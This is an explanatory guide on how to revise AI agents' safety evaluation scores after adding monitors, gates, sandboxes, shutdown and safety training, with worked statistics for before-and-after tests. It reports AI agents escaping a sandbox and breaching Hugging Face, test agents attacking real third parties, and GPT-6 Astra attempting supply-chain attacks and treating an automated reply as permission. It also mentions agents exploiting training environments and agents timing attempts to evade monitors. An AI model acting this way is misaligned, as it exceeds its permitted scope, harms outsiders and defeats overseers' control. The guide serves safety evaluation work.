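# Revising the evaluation scores of AI agents after safety mitigations are added

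## What an agent's evaluation score measures, before and after mitigations

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Its developer runs the model in a loop in which it reads the task, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output, for example by deleting a customer's files before anyone has read its reasoning, so testers examine its actions as well as its text.

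To evaluate an agent, testers put it in a working copy of the environment where it will operate, give it a set of tasks and record every step. An episode is one complete recorded run on one task. A grader, which may be a person, a script that inspects the final state of the machine, or another language model, marks each episode against criteria written beforehand. The score is usually the share of episodes that meet those criteria. It applies to the combination of model, tools, instructions and protections tested, and changing any of these can change the score.

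A mitigation is anything a developer adds to an agent or its surroundings to reduce harm. The pre-mitigation score is the result of an evaluation with the mitigation absent or switched off, and the post-mitigation score is the result of the same evaluation with it in place. People use the word "score" for several quantities, and a mitigation may change one without changing the others.

### Five different results

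Take, with invented figures, an agent that maintains a company's servers.

An agent's capability score measures how well it can do a task, including a dangerous one, when it tries. For example, if testers explicitly tell an agent to break into a practice server, with no mitigations in place, and it succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, its score is 60%. This score shows what the agent could do if someone misused it, but not how it behaves in ordinary use.

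The harm rate is the share of routine work episodes in which the agent carries out a harmful action that the testers defined in advance. If the agent does 1,000 routine maintenance jobs and in 20 of them wipes backups that nobody told it to touch, the harm rate is 2%. This rate applies to real work only if the agent behaves there as it does in the test. The agent may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

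An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the agent. If testers hide an instruction in a web page telling the agent to send out the password file, and the agent obeys in 30 of 200 attempts, the rate is 15%. A cleverer attacker may succeed more often against the same agent.

Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and scores how risky they look. If testers show it 50 actions they know are harmful and it flags 45, its recall is 90%. Recall has to be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions the monitor flags, because a monitor that flags every action has perfect recall but can't separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

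Residual risk is the expected harm that remains when all mitigations work as measured. Organisations usually express it as a rating. The company's reviewers might weigh the 2% harm rate, the one harmful action in ten that the monitor misses, the value of the backups and the time it takes to restore them, and settle on "moderate". The rating depends on the other four results, but also on judgements about severity and exposure that can't come from testing the agent.

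### The mitigations

Safety training changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on examples or feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests and avoids harmful actions. The other mitigations change only the model's surroundings.

A monitor only scores actions, so preventing one also requires a gate, a rule that uses the monitor's score or a human decision to run, refuse or stop an action. Real systems combine several monitors because thorough ones use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes using detectors that need little computing power to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. For the most serious alerts, the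 gate relies on a human decision, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A mitigation can also require a person to approve the agent's proposed action before it is taken, either every time or only when a monitor escalates the case.

Logging an agent's actions does not stop harm as it happens. How much a log helps depends on who reads it, how soon, and what they can still undo. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is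 decent evidence that the system can detect such an escape, but it cannot show whether the staff on duty would have believed the alert and acted on it.

OpenAI has built a shutdown mechanism that halts further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone needs to notice the trouble and decide to end the run.

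### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

Scoring a model before and after mitigation became a formal practice in December 2023, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI committed to tracking four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would rate the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without mitigations and once for the model with them. OpenAI promised to run the same evaluations on both versions.

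The pre-mitigation tests were meant to approximate the worst known case. OpenAI would test models with no mitigations in place, including base models given carefully tailored prompts and versions it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation tests, it would repeat the process on the safeguarded model, again looking for the worst case.

If a model's pre-mitigation level was "high", OpenAI had to harden its security, because a thief who copied the model could escape the mitigations. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation level was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that level was "high" or below. OpenAI included a template scorecard with entries marked as illustrative. In its autonomy row, a model that could buy server space for itself before mitigation failed to do so afterwards, and its level fell from medium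 to low.

OpenAI said that restricting access to trusted users might bring a model back to "medium", but the scheme's evaluations could not measure the effect of that mitigation. The restriction does not change the model's answers, so the same evaluation returns the same result. Either the model's rating stays the same, or someone lowers it by judgement, outside the test.

### What became of the post-mitigation score

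OpenAI (2025) restated the deployment rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. Two months later, it dropped the rule in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The change log describes a move away from "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and towards assessing each safeguard separately. Version 2 also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because, according to OpenAI, they had played no operational part. That reason is odd, since medium had been the highest level at which a model could be released. However, "medium or below" means the same as "not high", and version 2 kept the High threshold.

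Two reports replaced the two columns. The first is the Capabilities Report, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as the former scorecard, renamed. It records whether a model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. To test this, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and supporting software available. The second, the Safeguards Report, lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and recommends whether to deploy the model, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

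A mitigation therefore no longer lowers the capability level. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Astra remained Critical with those safeguards in place. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to argue that the safeguards lowered Astra's score to "medium" before deploying it.

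The change log does not explain why the old approach was flawed, but a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, offers a reason: safeguards mostly work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but fail when a user tries to get round them. A capability test consists largely of direct questions and tasks. A model with refusal training declines to answer them, so its score collapses and it appears to have lost the dangerous ability. The ability is still available to anyone with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into complying. The flaw was to treat a test of ability as a measure of how well safeguards resist circumvention. However, OpenAI's 2023 text also promised a worst-case search after mitigation, which would have had to include jailbreaks.

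According to the same commentary, the replacement is vague because safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk and the framework sets no level of assurance. I think this criticism is right, though limited, and the vagueness is a drawback of the change.

A published limit of "medium", however poorly OpenAI measured it, gave outsiders something to hold the company to.

### The case for publishing both scores

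A month before OpenAI's revision, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* for more reporting of results from both before and after mitigations. They hold that neither result can substitute for the other. The pre-mitigation result estimates how much harm someone could do after defeating the safeguards, whether by jailbreaking the model, fine-tuning it to stop refusing or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The post-mitigation result estimates how much harm someone could do with the safeguards in place. It gives only a lower bound, because nobody can list every jailbreak in advance.

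Together, the two give four combinations. The last column of the table shows where four models from 2024 that the researchers tested fall among them, assuming that 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge is too high.

| Dangerous capability before mitigation | Response to dangerous requests after mitigation | What Bowen and colleagues infer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses | Probably safe to offer online, and even to release the weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
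| Low | Complies | May be safe to deploy now, but the developer needs better mitigations before its next, more capable model | None |
| High | Refuses | May be safe behind a restricted interface; the developer must guard the weights and be very careful about offering fine-tuning | o1 |
| High | Complies | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the mitigations improve | GPT-4o |

The researchers had no access to unmitigated models, so they used scores on WMDP-Chem as a stand-in for pre-mitigation scores. WMDP-Chem is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry that sound harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. For the post-mitigation measure, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that a weapon-maker might type, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier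 marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and the other three models with 10–15%.

If each of the 39 requests counts as either answered or refused, 15% is about six of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 30%. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is probably real, but 39 requests are too few to distinguish the three low scorers from one another, or to establish that all three fall below the 20% compliance limit that the team used in its later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). Bowen and colleagues call their limits arbitrary and show that raising the accuracy limit to 80% would move GPT-4o up to the second row of the table and o1 into the first.

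Another experiment supports the claim that refusal hides ability without removing it. When the team fine-tuned open Llama-3 models to always be helpful, refusals fell sharply and accuracy on the chemistry questions held steady.

Bowen and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step that a system is safe enough for a stated use, needs only one good argument. A developer who shows that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or that it reliably refuses, could then stop testing. They reply that evaluations also help with planning, because a weak model that complies with every request suggests that its successor could be dangerous. Another objection is that capability tests underestimate what a model can do. They agree, and recommend that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and allow a margin for error. They concede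 more about misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful ends without any malicious user, because their proposal addresses misuse. For an agent that wipes backups on a routine job, the refusal rate matters much less than the harm rate.

The paper and OpenAI's revision are closer than they look, even though one asks for post-mitigation results and the other abandons a post-mitigation score. Bowen and colleagues want a capability result from an unrestricted model, a compliance result from the restricted one, and a separate test of how easily an attacker can get round the restrictions, rather than a repeat of the capability test that yields a lower score. OpenAI's two reports divide the work in much the same way. The paper would also require developers to publish the results and to test safeguards even on models that fall below the danger threshold.

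### What developers report

In their survey of early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely evaluated models both before and after mitigations. OpenAI did best, publishing detailed results for both versions alongside o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 on CBRN tasks and stated whether they crossed its thresholds, but it did not define "low-refusal" or report post-mitigation results. Google reported only on the mitigated Gemini 1.5, which customers could at the time fine-tune on any data they liked, and it said that refusals had increased but gave no rate. Meta's public account of CBRN testing for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that left unclear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a cursory post-mitigation check of Qwen-2, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3.

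Labels indicating whether a score was measured before or after mitigations were also unreliable. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. A reader who treated those results as pre-mitigation scores would have underestimated the models' ability. Outside evaluators could seldom correct such errors because they mostly worked through the public interface, where the models already had mitigations.

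That survey appears to be the most recent direct count of paired reporting, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating both models and safeguards at each of three stages, from research to public release, with a safety review before a model advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers' safety frameworks differ in their risk tiers, their thresholds and how often they require evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework because it provides for updating mitigations after release but doesn't clearly commit the developer to measuring them.

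The record is even thinner for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents and finds that most lack any safety evaluations, let alone matched scores from before and after mitigations. Part of the problem is that control of an agent can be divided between the company that provides it and its customers. HubSpot, a business software company, runs the systems behind its Breeze agent but may leave the agent's design and configuration to customers, and may see only part of how they use it. Customers' agents can then have different tools and mitigations, so a score that HubSpot measured on its own configuration may not hold for theirs.

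## Decide which scores supervision, logging and shutdown can change

Anyone revising an agent's scores should first write down the causal path by which the new mitigation is supposed to reduce harm. The description should be as specific as "the monitor flags a deletion, the gate holds it and an engineer refuses it", rather than a general claim such as "we have strengthened oversight". The reviser should then change only the scores that this path affects and keep the others from the earlier evaluation.

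Safety engineers often draw such paths as a bow-tie, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers to draw one for a risk in an agent product they had worked on, marking which controls acted on the causes and which on the consequences. The developers had many controls to include, such as human oversight and limits on the agent's actions, but they lacked reliable ways to find out whether these worked. Drawing the diagram helps a reviser work out which score should change, but the reviser still needs a test to find out whether it has.

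### The three factors in residual harm

The paths are easier to compare when residual harm is written as a product:

residual harm = (rate of attempted harm) × (1 − chance it is stopped in time) × (severity)

The rate of attempted harm is the share of episodes in which the agent starts a harmful action, whether or not it finishes. The middle factor is the share of those attempts that nothing stops before they cause damage. Severity is the average damage from an attempt that nothing stops, measured in money, hours of lost service or another unit. Multiplying the first two factors gives the harm rate, assuming that every attempt succeeds unless something stops it. That assumption is cautious, since agents also fail on their own.

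Suppose an agent attempts harm in 5% of episodes, a monitor catches 80% of the attempts, and staff respond in time to 75% of the resulting alerts. In 1,000 episodes, the agent makes 50 attempts, of which the monitor flags 40 and staff stop 30. The other 20 succeed because the monitor misses 10 and staff respond too late to 10. Monitor and staff together prevent 60% of the harm (0.80 × 0.75), and the harm rate falls from 5% to 2%.

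The true rate is 2%, twice the 1% you would get by considering only the monitor's recall and multiplying 5% by the 20% it misses. If the company had only added logs, the rate would stay at 5%, because logs don't prevent an attempt from causing damage.

The calculation also shows how much improving either the monitor or the staff response could reduce harm. If staff respond in time to 75% of alerts, even a perfect monitor would leave a harm rate of 1.25%. If the monitor's recall is 80%, the harm rate would still be 1% even if staff responded to every alert in time. Recall has to be tested on actions known to be harmful, and response time has to be tested with the people who will be on duty.

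This example assumes that a stop ends the episode. Some gates block a single action but let the agent continue, so it can try another route. If the agent tries three times, and the monitor and staff together have a 60% chance of stopping each try, independent of the other tries, at least one try gets through in 78% of these episodes. The harm rate is then 3.9%.

A single average for severity can also hide the worst cases. Suppose 45 of the 50 attempts would cost $1,000 each and the other five would cost $20,000 each, for a total of $145,000. If the 30 attempts that staff stop are all $1,000 ones, staff prevent 60% of the harmful episodes but only about 21% of the cost. It is safer to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm and add up the results.

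### What each mitigation acts on

Safety training should make a model attempt fewer harmful actions, so it can lower the harm rate and the attack success rate. It should not lower the capability score, because it hides abilities without removing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that fine-tuning on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo the training.

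A gate acts on the second factor, and so does human approval if the person decides before the agent acts. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a yes-or-no questionnaire for security staff, recommends giving the user the final word before an agent takes an irreversible action with serious consequences. If the user sees the action only afterwards, the step is logging rather than approval.

Narrower permissions and sandboxes (closed environments where an agent can run code without reaching other systems) can change the second factor or the third. An agent without access to the backups can't wipe them, and one that can reach only a single customer's files can still do damage, but less. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these limits still hold when other safeguards fail.

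How much harm a shutdown mechanism prevents depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If an agent deletes 1,000 files at a steady rate over ten minutes, stopping it after two minutes saves 800. Stopping an agent after it has sent a confidential email does not undo the disclosure. Shutdown can therefore reduce severity without changing the harm rate. In the earlier example, if the staff who arrive late for 10 alerts halve the damage in each case, harm still occurs in 2% of episodes, but the total damage equals what harm in 1.5% of episodes would have caused without the late stops.

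Logging is the mitigation most likely to be given too much credit. Google's questionnaire and some rating formulas count it as a mitigation, but the explanation accompanying the questionnaire says that logs let people detect an agent's rogue actions and take corrective measures, so someone still has to read the logs in time.

An alert may not prevent harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May 2026. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, and the breach came in July. For the June alert, detection worked but the chance of a timely response turned out to be zero, so multiplying the chances of detection and timely response gives zero.

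A person who knows that the logs will identify them may decide against misusing the agent, which lowers the rate of attempts by human attackers. A record of exactly which files an agent changed also makes repair quicker, which lowers severity. Either effect could justify a lower residual risk, but the developer has to show that the effect is real, for instance by timing a restoration drill with and without the new logs.

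The table gives the default for each mitigation. "Keep" means the earlier score stands, and "can fall" means the mitigation gives a reason to test again.

| Mitigation | Capability score | Harm rate | Attack success rate | Recall | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Keep | Can fall | Can fall | Test again, as the remaining harmful actions may look different | Can fall |
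| Monitor with a gate | Keep | Can fall | Can fall | Measure for this monitor | Can fall |
| Monitor without a gate | Keep | Keep, unless staff act on alerts in time | Keep, unless staff act on alerts in time | Measure for this monitor | Keep, unless staff act on alerts |
| Human approval before the action | Keep | Can fall | Can fall | Measure for these reviewers | Can fall |
| Narrower permissions or a sandbox | Keep | Can fall for actions now out of reach | Can fall for actions now out of reach | Keep | Can fall |
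| Shutdown | Keep | Can fall only if the stop comes before the harmful action is complete | Same condition | Keep | Can fall, mainly through severity |
| Logging alone | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless a monitor reads the new logs | Keep, unless tests show deterrence or faster repair |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from the model | Can fall | Can fall | Can fall | Test again | Can fall |

### Why outside controls leave the capability score alone

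A monitor, gate or sandbox changes the outcome of an agent's actions but not the agent's abilities. Someone who lowers the capability score because of such a control assumes that it will work and will be present wherever the model runs.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models involved in the Hugging Face breach lacked the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI reasonably cites this as a reason not to treat the incident as typical of its products, but a capability score lowered because of those safeguards would have been wrong in the setting where the harm occurred.

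Developers may also deliberately give safety researchers or verified medical researchers a version with reduced mitigations, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee (reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

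AISI's capability result of December 2026 shows how to keep the two matters separate. The institute built Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network, and had models try to take control of the network's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, and that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team responding to the attack.

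OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This matters for how easily a member of the public could use the model to break into a network, but it is not a reason to lower the score of 12 out of 12.

A capability score can still change for other reasons, such as a fault in the test. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so their success is weaker evidence of an ability to break in from outside than it appears to be. AISI plans to test separate starting positions inside and outside the network.

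The capability score should also be revised when a mitigation removes an ability from the model itself, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering worked well in openly available protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect. The new score should therefore include a result from a version that testers have fine-tuned to try to recover the ability.

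### Capability, behaviour and containment

Capability is what an agent can do, behaviour is what it tries to do in a given situation, and containment is what its surroundings let it complete. One evaluation can produce evidence about all three, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

AISI learned this from its own incident in July 2026. It had set agents to attack a simulated network and told them which parts were in scope. It had also turned off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to detect and block hacking, "to measure underlying capability", in OpenAI's words. AISI had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 actions aimed at real third parties, including attempts to slip malicious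 code into an open-source project.

Turning off the classifiers was reasonable for a capability test. The attacks on outsiders were evidence about behaviour, and the open connection was a gap in containment. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised by that gap and was not surprised by the attacks, given the set-up. Testers who turn off a control to measure capability need another control to contain what the agent does.

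In September, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tests for this behaviour using only simulated systems. In each of its 100 scenarios, a model faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run, on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Another language model generated the responses of the network and the people on it.

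The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In AISI's technical report, Astra reached the most severe stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code, which the software's simulated maintainer could still reject, although Help Net Security describes the attacks as completed.

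The 29.2% is therefore a rate of attempted harm, the first factor in the product, measured on tasks likely to provoke it. It is not a capability score, because nobody had asked Astra to attack anyone outside the exercise. It also doesn't predict what customers will experience, because their tasks differ and their version has the classifiers on. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but did not measure how much. A post-mitigation figure would require running the same scenarios with the classifiers on.

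The rate also depends partly on ability. Many runs ended with a model unable to get past a simulated CAPTCHA while creating a fake account, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol could come from Astra being better at the early steps rather than more inclined to attack. Another possible explanation is that Astra more often noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which it sometimes gave as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the increase this explains, though they also found Astra attacking targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

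In OpenAI's own simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because an agent that behaves better on ordinary coding work may behave worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise with an open internet connection. A reviser therefore can't assume that a lower rate of attempted harm on one set of tasks will hold on another.

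Souly and colleagues also tested a one-sentence mitigation. To the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing, they added a statement that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Severe attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). Because both versions used the same scenarios, this is strong evidence that the instruction reduced attempts in them. The remaining attack rate is less certain. Treating the 49 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 19%, and the real uncertainty is wider because the runs come from only ten scenarios. The instruction does nothing to stop an attack once it has begun.

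In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the test software sent its standard automated reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. Someone listing mitigations could mistake this arrangement for a human approval step, although it involved no human and could not stop any action.

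### Suppressing harm and reducing misalignment

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI conflates suppressing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing misalignment. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he calls outside controls a fine extra layer of defence. But he is troubled that people have come to expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem for a planned deployment.

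For a company deploying an agent, the obvious answer is that any mitigation that reduces harm should change the score, whatever caused the harm. Its customers lose the same files whether the agent was misaligned, confused or tricked, and they lose fewer if a gate cuts the harm rate from 5% to 2%. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a reply to Mowshowitz, gives this position some support. It treats the Hugging Face breach as a failure of both alignment and containment, and says that many failures to follow instructions or stay in scope can be tested like other system faults. It makes an exception for a model that strategically works out how to defeat the tests.

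The company's answer is sound for the system and conditions it tested. It can't support a claim about the agent itself, because without the gate the rate goes back to 5%. The calculation also assumes that the 60% chance of stopping an attempt depends only on the monitor and the staff. An agent that deliberately timed its attempts could push that chance well below 60%, which would raise the harm rate.

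Mowshowitz's complaint also applies when a developer decides what to fix. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A gate might block the resulting actions, but the faulty rewards would still be there when OpenAI trained its next model.

The deployer can therefore claim the lower harm rate, but should report the rate of attempted harm separately. The reviser should lower that second rate only if the agent attempts less harm, not because a new gate was added. Even then, the reviser has to ask whether training has made the agent safer or has only taught it to avoid the actions the test detects.

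## Run a fair before-and-after comparison

Once a reviser knows which scores a mitigation could change, testers measure the change. They run the agent on the same tasks with and without the mitigation, keep everything else the same, and compare the results task by task.

This example uses the same server-maintenance agent as before, with invented figures. Its developer has added a monitor with an automatic gate. The testers assemble 400 maintenance jobs in which the agent could cause harm, such as freeing disk space on a machine where old backups sit beside temporary files. They use these jobs because harm would be too rare to measure on ordinary ones. The harm rates below therefore apply to jobs of this kind and would overstate the harm in a normal week's work.

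### Set the rules before the first run

Before running anything, the testers write down what counts as harm, how they will analyse the results and what result would justify a lower score.

Harm here means that the agent deletes, overwrites or exposes data that the job did not require it to touch. A grader can check this against the state of the machine after each episode. The testers count blocked attempts separately. They set these rules before reading the episodes, because otherwise they could easily decide borderline cases in the monitor's favour without noticing.

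The testers will accept a lower harm rate if the 95% interval for the reduction is entirely above 2 percentage points. They will recommend the monitor only if it meets this condition and the share of jobs the agent completes drops by no more than 5 percentage points.

Some recent studies of agents work this way. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when tool-using agents should hold back from acting, fixed its criteria and thresholds before anyone looked at the corresponding results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, labels each analysis as planned or exploratory. The label matters because someone who tries 20 analyses of a mitigation that has no effect should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level.

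Official guidance only partly covers this kind of test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define precisely, and in advance, what they are measuring. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards from its scope, but says many of its practices also apply to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes agents in its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which it released for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

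### Keep everything else the same

The testers freeze the model version, its instructions, its tools, its agent framework (the software that runs its loop), and its limits on steps, time and cost. Changing any of these can affect the score as much as adding a mitigation. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test in which agents use working tools inside a sandbox, ran the same models in three frameworks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.8 out of 100 in one and 59.0 in another. A developer who changed frameworks while adding a monitor could mistake that difference for the monitor's effect.

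A time limit can bias the comparison. The agent has to wait while the monitor reads each action, so under a 30-minute limit it completes fewer steps with the monitor on and may do less harm only because it ran out of time. Limiting the number of steps instead avoids this. Alternating runs with and without the monitor is also safer than finishing one set before starting the other, because the company hosting a model may change it without notice.

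Scoring and prompts also have to stay the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators vary prompts to get each model's best performance, but in a before-and-after test of harm, a better prompt in only one of the two runs would act as a second mitigation.

Old logs can help estimate what a new gate would have blocked, but they can't replace fresh runs without the mitigation, especially if the testers keep only the tasks that went wrong. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of causing harm on each of 100 tasks. It causes harm on about 40 of them, and the testers re-run only those 40. Even with no mitigation, only about 16 would end in harm the second time, so harm would appear to have fallen by 60%.

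### The paired calculation

Without the monitor, 40 of the 400 jobs end in harm, and with it 12 do. Because the testers ran the same jobs both times, they can also count how many jobs had a different outcome.

| | Harm with the monitor | No harm with the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the monitor | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No harm without the monitor | 4 | 356 | 360 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

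The testers give a job +1 if it ended in harm only without the monitor, −1 if it ended in harm only with the monitor, and 0 if the outcome was the same both times. The fall in the harm rate is the average of these 400 values:

(32 − 4) / 400 = 0.07, or 7.0 percentage points

The variance of the values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

36/400 − 0.07² = 0.0851

The standard error of the average is √(0.0851/400) = 0.0146, and the 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0146, or about 4.1 to 9.9 points. The whole interval is above 2 points, so the result meets the testers' condition for accepting a lower harm rate.

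The testers can also judge the result by looking only at the 36 jobs whose outcome changed. If the monitor had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 32 to 4 would occur about twice in a million tests. The four jobs that ended in harm only with the monitor may reflect the agent's ordinary variation. The testers should still read them, because an agent that finds one route blocked may try a more damaging one.

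If the testers had used two unrelated sets of 400 jobs, the same totals would have given a wider interval, about 3.6 to 10.4 points. Pairing narrows it because some jobs are riskier than others, and comparing each job with itself removes much of that variation. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientists' real requests, also has the same grader score both runs in a pair, so a strict or lenient grader affects both alike.

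A similar calculation gives the number of jobs needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the 5% significance level, the number is roughly

8 × (share of jobs whose outcome changes) / (fall)²

If 9% of jobs change outcome and the score falls by 7 points, the test needs 8 × 0.09 / 0.07², or about 150 jobs. If only 3% change and the score falls by 2 points, it needs about 600. A small pilot can provide initial estimates of both percentages.

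The testers also need a rule for runs that crash. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 4.1% of runs on the Haiku 4.5 model failed to produce a usable plan under one condition and 5.9% under another. Dropping these runs could have biased the comparison, so the study reports its result three times: without them, with all of them counted as failed attacks, and with all of them counted as successful attacks. In the server example, suppose 10 of the runs with the monitor crashed and the testers counted them as harmless. If all 10 would have ended in harm, the number of harmful runs with the monitor would be 22 rather than 12, and the fall would be only 4.5 points.

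### Repeat the runs

An agent given the same job twice may take different steps, so it may touch the backups in one run but not in the other. One run per job is enough to estimate the average fall, but not to tell how much of the variation comes from the agent and how much from the jobs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates how many times each agent must run a whole benchmark for a comparison to detect a real improvement. With the typical variation in its experiments, detecting a 2-point gain at 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. A single run may be enough to detect a 10-point gain.

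Repeating a job doesn't add a new job to the sample. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biology data, averages the runs of each task and then calculates the interval from those averages. The testers might run each of the 400 jobs five times with the monitor and five times without it. A job that ends in harm three times without the monitor and never with it would then contribute a difference of 0.6. The sample would still be 400 differences, although the agent would have made 4,000 runs.

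*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through a comparison of two configurations on five tasks, with three runs of each. After averaging the repeats, it finds a gain of 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The interval includes zero, so the gain could be noise. Five tasks is a very small sample, and more repeats would help only up to a point.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that limit by dividing the variation into two parts, between tasks and within a task. If *B* is the variance of the mitigation's true effect between jobs, *W* the variance from run to run, *R* the number of repeats and *N* the number of jobs, then

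standard error = √((*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*)

Repeating each job reduces only the variance that comes from run-to-run variation. Suppose that this accounts for three quarters of the variance of 0.0851 in the server example. One run per job then gives a margin of ±2.9 points, and five runs reduce it to ±1.8. Repeats alone can't bring it below ±1.4, so the testers would need more jobs to reduce it further.

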